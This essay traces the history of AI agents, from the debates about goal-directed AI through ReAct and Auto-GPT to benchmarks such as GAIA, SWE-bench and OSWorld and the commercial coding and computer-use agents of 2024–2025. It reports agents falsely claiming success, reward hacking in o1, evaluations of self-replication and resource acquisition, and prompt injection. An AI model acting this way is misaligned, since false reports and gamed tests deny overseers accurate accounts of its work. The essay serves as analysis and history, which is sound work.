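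Grace then described how the world might look if each gap mattered, and two of her scenarios have very different implications for how quickly agents arrive. In one, AI systems with goals are everywhere, making films, directing traffic and trying to make Walmart profitable, but they behave like someone doing that job and don't try to remake the universe for it. This scenario concerns only the character of agents, so it is compatible with their arriving quickly. In the other, demand is mostly for systems like GPT that transform an input in some known way, and systems at least as agentic as humans are a small part of the economy. Rapid adoption of agents would be evidence against this scenario. Grace presented both as possibilities, not forecasts.

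Her most useful remark about pace is that each force towards goal-directedness has a finite strength, so it would change a given system at a particular rate. Nobody had measured that rate. The objection applies to almost everyone in the 2011 to 2019 debate, since a real incentive can still take thirty years to have its effect.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point. They argued that existing work had dealt with her objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoided them, but they did not address the time frame of a catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied more bluntly on Twitter that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. His reply is harder for Grace to answer, because he accepts that her house-tidying machine is possible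 but denies that a million of them would reduce the danger from one strong optimiser. On his view, the number of weak agents in use and the date they came into use are also nearly irrelevant to the risk.

### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) distinguished AI systems by how far ahead they plan. They counted writing software to a specification, designing a bridge and winning a chess game as short-term goals, because someone can judge the product on its own merits. They counted running a company for a decade as a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. They said short-term AI covers much more than tool AI and includes systems that drive cars and execute trades. A coding agent that works for three days would still be short-term by this definition.

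Barak and Edelman argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but for a day far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. They thought business and politics were similar, and supported this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 and earned three times as much. They reasoned that if raw information processing were the key to running a large company, such companies would pick leaders with much higher scores.

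Another argument is that long tasks are hard to learn by trial. Suppose a system receives a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a chance *q* of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − *q*)^*H*. If *q* is 1%, that chance is about 37% for a hundred steps but about 0.004% for a thousand, so the system would almost never reach a reward it could learn from. This is the clearest technical reason in these texts to expect agents to be slow at long tasks. The argument is weaker where a developer can reward partial progress or restart the system from a promising point, and the essay itself credits AlphaZero's success at chess partly to its ability to return to an earlier position.

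The essay's main claim is about what kind of agents would be powerful, but it also gives a loose timescale, expecting AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and much else "over the next few decades". In a thought experiment, it compares a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one run entirely by AI, and doubts that the second would have much of an advantage. Early success in programming would therefore make this timescale look slow without undermining the main claim.

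One reader objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the essay had to rule out all of them. Another objected to how the essay divided jobs, arguing that good software engineers plan a program's structure long before they see the benefits and mathematicians have followed research programmes for years without knowing whether they would succeed, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. The second objection is stronger because it means long-term planning is part of the occupations that Barak and Edelman expected AI to do best.

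Drexler (2023) reached a compatible view in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, which revisited his 2019 report on AI services. He judged that his abstract model fitted current reality "quite well", although the technology had diverged far from what he anticipated. He now described open agencies, in which systems delegate work to one another in flexible but fairly stable patterns, as an alternative to a single unified agent. He also repeated that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. The review thus gives no reason to expect a long wait for agents. It is about how people could organise AI systems, and its account would hold up poorly if one system came to do everything.

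Critics thought this was already happening. In a forum discussion that year, one argued that GPT-4 was more unified than readers of the 2019 report would have expected. The critic added that OpenAI sold it as a service for business reasons, and that the trend towards agents would soon overtake this strategy. A defender of Drexler conceded that GPT-4 was not very modular, but replied that it was still a bounded service whose copies did not plot together.

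### Long tasks and wanting

By late 2023, pessimists often heard that language models had turned out not to want much, and that people who had expected agents should change their minds. Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same. He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside the system. Long tasks are full of surprises, so a system that completes them must keep finding its way back to the target.

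Soares predicted that wanting would arrive together with the ability to finish long and varied projects, but he gave no date. If he is right, the fact that models lacked wanting in 2023 is poor evidence that later ones will lack it. Agents that finished such projects without the persistence he associated with wanting would count against his argument. His argument also implies that being an agent is partly a matter of degree, since, as he noted, chess programs already handle a fairly long task.

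The strongest reply was that the model itself need not want anything. Someone can repeatedly ask a model how to get some result given the latest obstacle, then carry out its suggestions. Together, the model and user meet Soares's definition of wanting, but the model has only answered questions, and the user can change the goal at any time. A defender of Soares agreed that this arrangement would be very safe but said it still counted as wanting. If it does, Soares's claim is hard to deny but is a much weaker warning, because the danger depends on wants that people can't see or control.

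When another commenter asked for a bet, he gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like" and that doing so would take real scientific progress. He answered that they could simply poll researchers. He expected most agency in practice to come from the scaffold, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise the plan, execute it and start again.

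## The first attempts at agents, up to the end of 2023

The first AI systems that learned to operate a computer contained no language model. Around 2013 the London company DeepMind began using reinforcement learning to train networks to play Atari video games. Each network received the pixels on the screen, chose a joystick movement and received a reward when the score rose. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, partly in a similar way. These systems were agents, but each could do only what it had been trained to do. DeepMind trained a separate network for every Atari game, and AlphaGo could not learn a different board game from an explanation of the rules.

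### Learning to use a computer from scratch

OpenAI tried to get past this with *Universe* (2016), a software platform that let a program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release offered about a thousand games and browser tasks. OpenAI hoped that a single agent trained on many of them could quickly master an unfamiliar one, and suggested that agents might one day manage someone's email or calendar.

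The early successes were mostly in games. OpenAI's starter agent took an hour to learn a very fast version of Pong. It scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while people scored −11. Browser tasks were harder. On some, the agent did not find the rewarded outcome by trial and error, so OpenAI had to train it to imitate recordings of people instead.

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) took the browser work further by paying people to write questions answerable on real websites and to record themselves answering with keyboard and mouse. They stored copies of the sites so that the tasks would not change. Agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of these tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

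The main obstacle was that an untrained agent hardly ever earns a reward, a problem Barak and Edelman later described for long tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web* describes a simulated flight-booking site with more than 14 million possible instructions and about 100 elements on the page. If a booking needed just five correct clicks in a row, each among 100 elements, an agent clicking at random would succeed once in 100⁵, or ten billion, attempts. A person can read the labels on the buttons, but an agent trained from scratch has to learn by trial and error how the labels relate to the instruction.

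Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the browser tasks at OpenAI, said in Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the project came "way too early". He blamed sparse rewards and the lack of an underlying language model. OpenAI's later practice fits his explanation. For ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, the team code-named the computer-use part "World of Bits 2" and began with a pretrained model that could already complete basic tasks. But one developer guessed, The Decoder reports, that the training used something like 100,000 times as much computation as in 2017, so the missing language model may be only part of the reason the earlier agents stayed narrow.

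Researchers built agents first and found them narrow. Broad ability came later, from systems trained to predict text, as Barak's forklift comparison would suggest. Most participants in the debate had instead expected a capable tool to come first and people to then turn it into an agent. The results from these years also went against Gwern's argument that acting makes a system more intelligent. They don't refute it, because he allowed for a period in which agents lacked the data and computation to benefit.

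### Connecting a language model to something

The GPT-3 experiment of June 2020 that Gwern cited used a command line, which is convenient to connect to a language model because it takes text and returns text.

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web, follow links and collect quotations before answering a question. It learned from human demonstrations and ratings, which *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) called expensive. WebGPT chose its own actions, as an agent does, but they all served to produce an answer, so its results were close to a tool's.

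In September 2022 the start-up Adept showed short videos of ACT-1, a model that took a typed request and carried it out in a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. The videos are poor evidence of how often it worked. Toolformer, which Meta published in February 2023, was less ambitious. Meta had a model insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and similar programs into ordinary text, then trained it on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. The model could use a tool in the middle of an answer, but it could not feed the result of one tool into another, so it could not pursue a goal over several steps.

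### The ReAct loop on one question

ReAct showed that making a general-purpose model act took little work. At each step *t*, the model receives a context of all observations *o* and actions *a* so far, (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), and writes the next action *a*ₜ. Yao and colleagues also let it write thoughts, which have no effect outside the model but join the context and so influence what it writes next.

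For factual questions, the scaffold gave the model three possible actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. One example run uses a question about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The model has to find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

In its first thought, the model plans to find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation. Its first action is to search for "Colorado orogeny", and the scaffold returns the opening sentences of that page. Its next thought is that they don't mention an eastern sector, so it looks up "eastern sector" on the same page. The observation is that this sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name refers to two regions, so the model searches for the one in the United States. That page gives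 a range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the model finishes with those figures.

A person wrote this run, and Yao and colleagues placed six such examples before each new question. Google's PaLM model then continued in the same style, without further training. A list of searches written in advance would have failed here, because the plan had to change when "High Plains" turned out to be ambiguous.

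The results were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require at least two Wikipedia passages, the loop got 27.4% exactly right, while the same model got 29.4% by reasoning from memory. On a test of checking factual claims, the loop did better, with 60.9% against 56.3%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers and found that invented facts explained 56% of the failures from memory and none of the loop's. Faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of the loop's errors, and unhelpful searches for another 23%. The loop's successful runs were also short, and less than 1% of them took seven steps.

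ReAct did better on tasks that consisted of taking actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent might have to find a piece of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. ReAct completed 71% of 134 unfamiliar games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average. An earlier system completed 37% at best, even though it had learned from 100,000 expert runs for each type of task and ReAct had seen two examples. In a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with about 29% for systems trained on that shop and 60% for human experts. These results are the strongest evidence from the period that a language model supplied what Universe had lacked.

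*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason for this success. Its experiments suggest that alternating thoughts with actions contributed little in household games, and that the model did well because the examples in its prompt closely resembled the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect its performance. If that is right, the model was copying the examples more than it was planning. ReAct was still a working attempt, but its scores were a poor guide to how the same loop would handle an open-ended goal with no similar example to copy.

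ReAct appeared in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT. So by the loosest threshold for arrival, language-model agents existed in research before the usual starting date. WebGPT arguably met that threshold almost a year earlier.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Most people first heard of such agents in spring 2023. On 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which connected the chatbot to outside services, including a web browser and a program for running code. About a week later, four months after ChatGPT's release, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT. The user gave it a role and a few goals in ordinary language, and its scaffold repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for a thought, a plan, some self-criticism and a command. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time and worked from a to-do list. It used separate prompts to have the model do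 the first task, add tasks based on the result, and put the list in order.

Both programs were close to the simple master program that Tallinn had described in 2011, and how quickly they appeared supports his view that connecting one would be easy. Karnofsky had expected people to hold back until they were confident of safety. Yao and colleagues did so, restricting their agent to Wikipedia and a shop where it could not make real purchases, and they warned of the dangers of wider access. Auto-GPT ran on people's own computers with access to the open web. It asked the user to approve each command by default, but a setting turned this off. Users could therefore remove the checks on the first day, rather than after a trial had shown that a step worked, as Karnofsky had imagined.

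Early users often found that Auto-GPT repeated itself, drifted from the goal or reported success it hadn't achieved. The loop could plausibly cause each of these failures. Everything the model writes becomes part of its next input, and a model trained to continue text is liable to follow repetition with more repetition. Yao and colleagues suspected that their own agent repeated itself partly because it always chose the most probable next word.

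Agents wandered partly because GPT-4 could accept only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long run the scaffold had to leave out or compress earlier steps. The stated goal stayed in the prompt, but the record of what the agent had already tried might not, and a subtask that the model had invented could take up the rest of the run.

An agent could mark a failed task as complete because the model determined when to stop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon and save the price in a file. The model writes an invented price, the scaffold confirms that the file exists, and the model marks the task complete. Nothing in the loop checks the price against an airline's. Longer tasks leave more room for any of these errors.

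### The tests of 2023

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between attempts and useful results. It contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight steps and eight minutes to answer it, mostly spent searching and clicking. Every question has a single short answer, so a program can mark it, and a system that gets one step wrong usually scores nothing on that question.

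People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking an average of 6 to 17 minutes per question depending on difficulty. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, with about 30% of the easiest questions right and none of the hardest. The human score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers repaired or removed questions their annotators disagreed on, but that could hardly explain a 77-point difference.

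The 15% also overstates what GPT-4 could do on its own, because it could not yet choose its plugins. The researchers chose them by hand for each question, using their best guess of what it needed. Auto-GPT selected its tools automatically, but Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing and thought its prompts and settings might be partly to blame. *Eliza* (2025), which describes a later agent framework, gives Auto-GPT's scores as 15% on the easiest questions, under 1% on the middle level and zero on the hardest, for an average of 5%. GPT-4 with no tools averaged 4%. Auto-GPT answered a few more of the short, easy questions than GPT-4 alone, but slightly fewer of the longer ones at the middle level.

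They judged that a person working with GPT-4 and its plugins gave the best score for the time spent. Karnofsky had expected this kind of human-computer team to come before independent machines, and in late 2023 it was still ahead of them.

*WebArena*, which Zhou and colleagues released in July 2023, tested whether agents could make changes on websites, whereas GAIA questions never require them to do more there than click. Its 812 tasks used working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and similar services, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved the result. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed about 78%. SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software that later became a standard measure of coding agents, followed in October.

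ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR, studied whether an agent could survive without human help. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers, and OpenAI reported that it was ineffective at both. That summer, ARC Evals published a fuller evaluation of four simple agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password among a computer's files to running a targeted phishing campaign. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on others. The evaluation had no human score for comparison, and because it used only twelve tasks and simple scaffolds, its result was a rough lower limit on what the models could do.

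By the end of 2023, agents were well past the first threshold but not close to producing useful results. A year after ChatGPT's release, systems that anyone could set up in an afternoon still failed at most errands that an ordinary person could finish in 15 minutes. Mialon and colleagues thought their test, GAIA, left room for improvement "in the coming months and perhaps years". In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agent scored 64.8% on 165 of the GAIA questions, using a model released in May 2025.

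## 2024 and 2025: coding agents and computer-use agents become products

Auto-GPT was free apart from the fees for GPT-4, and most people who tried it got little done. By the summer of 2025, companies were selling agents that repaired software or filled in web forms, some for $200 a month or more. The basic loop had hardly changed, but the models were much better and could take in more text, and scaffolds gave them better commands and feedback. Coding agents improved first, largely because checking code by computer takes little time or computing power.

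### A test made from old bug reports

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A programmer who repairs a fault there submits the change as a pull request, often with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python and used programs to discard those without a suitable test, which left 2,294 tasks. The system receives the fault report and the code from before the repair. It succeeds if its change passes the new tests without breaking anything the old ones cover.

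The best model in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that shared words with the report, and Claude 2 had to write the whole repair in one go without running anything, so it wasn't working as an agent. Its context window, the text it could take in at once, held 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average project had 438,000 lines of code. When the researchers raised the limit on its input from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the selection was more likely to contain the file that needed changing, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%.

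### Devin and its demonstration

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) called it "fully autonomous" and said it could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Devin had a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer) and other tools that programmers use, so it could look around a project, run the code and try again. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, or 13.86%, about seven times Claude 2's rate.

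In one successful run, the loop let Devin correct its own mistake. A bug report for a machine-learning library included a suggested line of code, which Devin inserted exactly as described. The line used a variable that didn't yet exist, so Devin got an error when it ran a test. It then corrected the line and passed. ChatGPT had made a similar mistake with the broken Go program in 2022, but could only ask the user what happened. Devin's failures were often incomplete repairs. One task required adding an option to every dataset in the same library, and Devin received no credit because it changed several but missed two.

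Cognition also said that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and news outlets repeated the claim, as in The Daily Star's *Meet Devin, the AI software engineer*. In April the software developer Carl Brown disputed the demonstration on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, he objected that Devin had not done the advertised job and had generated errors of its own. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up existing software, and Brown argued that Devin had spent much of the video repairing files it had created. The dispute soon led to headlines such as 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying*.

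Brown's criticism undermines the claim about freelance work but barely affects the SWE-bench score, because Cognition published Devin's code changes for others to check. Even so, an agent that scored about 14% was far from able to replace an engineer.

Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, a report by users, counts 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks. The users found no way to predict which tasks would work, and tasks similar to their early successes failed in unexpected ways. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but the unpredictability is a serious problem for delegation, because a customer who can't tell which tasks will succeed has to check all the work.

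### Commands designed for a model

Three weeks after Devin's announcement, several of the researchers behind SWE-bench released a coding agent and its code. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a 300-task portion of SWE-bench, keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounded it. The model solved 2.67% of the tasks when it wrote each repair in one go, as Claude 2 had. It solved 11.00% when it could run commands in a loop through an ordinary shell, and 18.00% when it had commands designed for it. The simple loop that Tallinn had described therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the specially designed commands accounted for the rest.

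A shell is a poor interface for a language model. A command may print thousands of irrelevant lines or change a file without confirming what it did. SWE-agent showed the model 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. Its edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a linter rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. The score fell to 15.0% without the linter and to 10.3% without the edit command. Features designed for people sometimes hurt performance. When the agent could step through search results one by one, as a programmer does in an editor, it tended to inspect every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window, and it did worse than with no special search command at all.

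Longer context windows helped mainly by leaving room for more steps. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens, four times as many as the version of GPT-4 that Jimenez and colleagues had tested. But the agent did worse when its input included the full output of every earlier step, so the scaffold shortened all but the last five outputs to one line each. Auto-GPT's scaffold had also needed a way to select what to leave out, with much less room.

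The agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench. Its successful runs typically took 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21. Any attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues therefore suspected that a bigger budget would improve results little. The model had to get better at noticing and undoing its mistakes, and a scaffold could give only limited help with that.

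### Rewarding code that passes its tests

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The agent in the ReAct experiments had also written thoughts, but it had picked up the style from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts themselves. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one wasn't working, which Auto-GPT had rarely managed. On a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 placed in the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from the 11th for GPT-4o.

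The gains were uneven. People comparing anonymous answers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that were mostly about language. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, and that the advance was greatest where answers are easy to verify.

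OpenAI did not publish the details of its training, but an invented example shows how a common form of the method works on code. A calendar program wrongly gives the year 1900 a 29 February, because it treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Four tests, hidden from the model, check that the program treats 2000 and 2024 as leap years but not 1900 or 2100.

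The training software gives the model the fault report and the code, and has it make eight attempts. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one, it adds an exception for 1900 and stops, and the test for 2100 fails. In five others, it excludes every year divisible by 100, which breaks the year 2000. In the last two, it makes the same mistake but then tries a few years, finds that 2000 gives the wrong answer, and adds the missing rule. Those two attempts pass all four tests and earn a reward of 1 each, while the other six earn 0.

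The software then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the average for the group, *r̄*:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

The average is 2/8, or 0.25, so *A* is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The software adjusts the model to make the words and commands in the successful attempts slightly more likely, and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to *A*. Nobody instructed the model to test its repair, but both successful attempts included that step, so the model becomes a little more likely to take it on the next fault. Some useless step may also have become more likely. Over many thousands of faults, steps that usually help should keep becoming more likely, while chance changes to the useless ones roughly cancel out.

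If all eight attempts fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is about 90% when *p* is 25% but under 8% when *p* is 1%. The World of Bits agents started with a far smaller *p*. A language model already trained on a lot of code starts with a reasonable chance of fixing easy faults, and as it improves, it begins to fix harder ones.

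The same procedure works poorly for a marketing plan. No program can check whether the plan is good, and sales figures may take months to arrive and also depend on prices, competitors and luck. A developer could pay people to rate the plans, but they would reward whatever impressed them, much as ChatGPT's raters did. They would also be far slower than software tests, which can grade attempts all night on thousands of copies of the problem.

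Checks that are easy to run are useful after training too. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The system wrote many candidate solutions and chose 50 per problem to submit, partly by running them on tests. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

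Training against tests rewards any code that passes them, even if it fails in cases they don't cover. If the calendar tests had covered only 1900, the exception for that year would have passed them all, and training would have encouraged more fixes like it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI noted some instances of it in o1.

These results partly support Gwern's argument that systems learn more by acting. The model in the calendar example improves by learning from the results of its own code changes, and it could not learn its own habitual mistakes from records of other people's repairs. But the method depends on training on prediction having already made the model fairly capable, as Barak's forklift comparison suggests. Bengio and colleagues add that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs.

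### Working a computer through its screen

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024), the best-known test of computer use, has 369 tasks on a simulated desktop computer with a web browser, an email program, office software and an image editor. Computer-science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The best agent in the paper completed 12.24%. It used GPT-4 and worked from a text list of the buttons and boxes on the screen, with their positions, instead of screenshots. Among models given only screenshots, the highest score was 5.80%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 2.42%.

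Scores this low are very weak evidence of ability, because an agent that declared failure on every task would score about 8%. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because an application no longer has the requested feature, and an agent gets full marks on these by declaring failure.

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a version of Claude that could use a computer. Willison (2024) explains in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the customer supplies the computer and sends Claude a screenshot with the request. Claude works out the pixel coordinates of the button it needs and returns an instruction to click there. The customer's software performs the click and sends a new screenshot. In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic reports that it trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without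 internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other programs. OpenAI had hoped for that kind of transfer from Universe in 2016.

The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots, against 7.8% for the next best system, and 22.0% when allowed more steps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). It had trouble scrolling and dragging, and because it saw the screen as a series of still pictures, it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. Another time, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

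When Anthropic released its computer-use feature, it described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone." The trials that Karnofsky had imagined were taking place on customers' computers, which is evidence against his expectation that developers would be cautious. Anthropic argued that it was safer to discover problems while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it advised customers to begin with low-risk tasks. One problem it expected was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will follow them.

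### The agents of 2025

In the first seven months of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released five more agents. The table gives the date each system first became available or, for Devin, the date Cognition announced it.

| Date | Agent | What it works on | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Devin (Cognition) | Code, through a shell and other programming tools | Selected customers |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude's computer use (Anthropic) | Any program, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Developers |
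| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Websites, through a browser on OpenAI's computers | US subscribers paying $200 a month |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | Web pages and documents, for a written report | Subscribers paying $200 a month |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Code on the programmer's own computer | A limited preview, then general release in May |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | A copy of the customer's code on OpenAI's computers | Business customers and $200 subscribers |
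| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Websites, files and a command line | Paying subscribers |

Users kept some control over all the products of 2025. Operator handed the browser back to the user when a site required a password, and asked for confirmation before actions such as placing an order. Claude Code by default asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a potentially damaging command, though users could relax this. Codex, which had the same name as OpenAI's earlier code model, returned its changes for a programmer to accept or reject. Deep Research chose its own searches, sometimes for half an hour, but like WebGPT it used them only to produce an answer, which in its case was a report with citations. ChatGPT agent combined Deep Research's methods with Operator's browser, so the same system could read about hotels and then start to book one.

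Claude's computer use met the second threshold for arrival, a product on sale, a little under 23 months after ChatGPT's release, and Devin met it after about 24. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers did not get an agent that could act on websites until July 2025, more than two and a half years after the release. Companies took much longer to sell agents than enthusiasts had taken to build them, as Auto-GPT appeared after only four months. Some of the delay looks like caution, but a product that failed as often as Auto-GPT would also have been hard to sell.

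### Why coding moved ahead

When Anthropic launched computer use, the model behind it scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the coding test, and 14.9% on OSWorld. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap is striking because most people who use a computer at work could do an OSWorld task in a few minutes, while very few could repair a large Python library.

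Part of the explanation is the work needed to check an agent's results. Jimenez and colleagues could use tests that programmers had already written. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours preparing 369 tasks, or almost five hours each, including roughly two hours per task on the script that checks the result. A developer may want many thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and at that scale the difference in work becomes very large.

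Coding agents also work almost entirely in text, which language models handle best, while an agent that works through a screen has to find and click small buttons. OSWorld's results suggest that this difference matters. Given a screenshot and a text description of the screen, GPT-4o completed 41.67% of operating-system tasks, where typed commands are often enough, but only 6.16% of office-software tasks. People scored 75% and 72% on the same groups. The operating-system group has only about two dozen tasks, so its percentage is rough, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

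Mistakes in code are usually easier to undo as well. A programmer can discard a bad change before anyone else uses it, whereas a sent email or a paid invoice is hard to take back. A coding agent can therefore fail fairly often and still save time, as long as the programmer reads what it produces. The people building agents were mostly programmers, so they could try them on their own work the same day.

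Drexler's criteria for delegation (modest stakes and clear tests of success) predict this order quite well. So does Barak and Edelman's division of jobs, which put writing software among the short-term goals where AI would do best. They expected AI to surpass people at it in the "next few decades", which looked slow by the summer of 2025, when the best agents completed half of the software tasks that take a person about two hours.

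### The end of SWE-bench, and OSWorld at the human score

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.4% of these, and its October 2024 upgrade solved 49.0%. The upgrade scored higher than o1-preview, a reasoning model, so reasoning models were not yet essential to a good coding agent. The best score was 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% six months later, when OpenAI stopped using the test.

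OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed unless its author had chosen that name. Cognition had encountered the same kind of fault in March 2024, in a test that required the exact wording of an error message. Other tests in OpenAI's review checked for repairs that were not part of the problem described.

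About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A system that solved only the others would score roughly 84%, so 80.9% already left little room for improvement. That score is also hard to interpret because the models had seen some of the answers. Given a few words from one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix, including a condition that the hint did not mention. OpenAI found similar signs in models from Anthropic and Google. It recommended that developers report results on another test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer such cases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older test "Flawed".

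Memorization probably doesn't explain the earlier progress. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on problems from 2023 as on older ones, and Yang and colleagues found no link between an issue's age and their agent's success. Claude 2 was presumably trained on much of the same public code and still solved only 1.96% of the problems. The last few percentage points gained are very weak evidence that coding agents improved, but the rise over the first two years is good evidence that they did, even though percentages on the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable.

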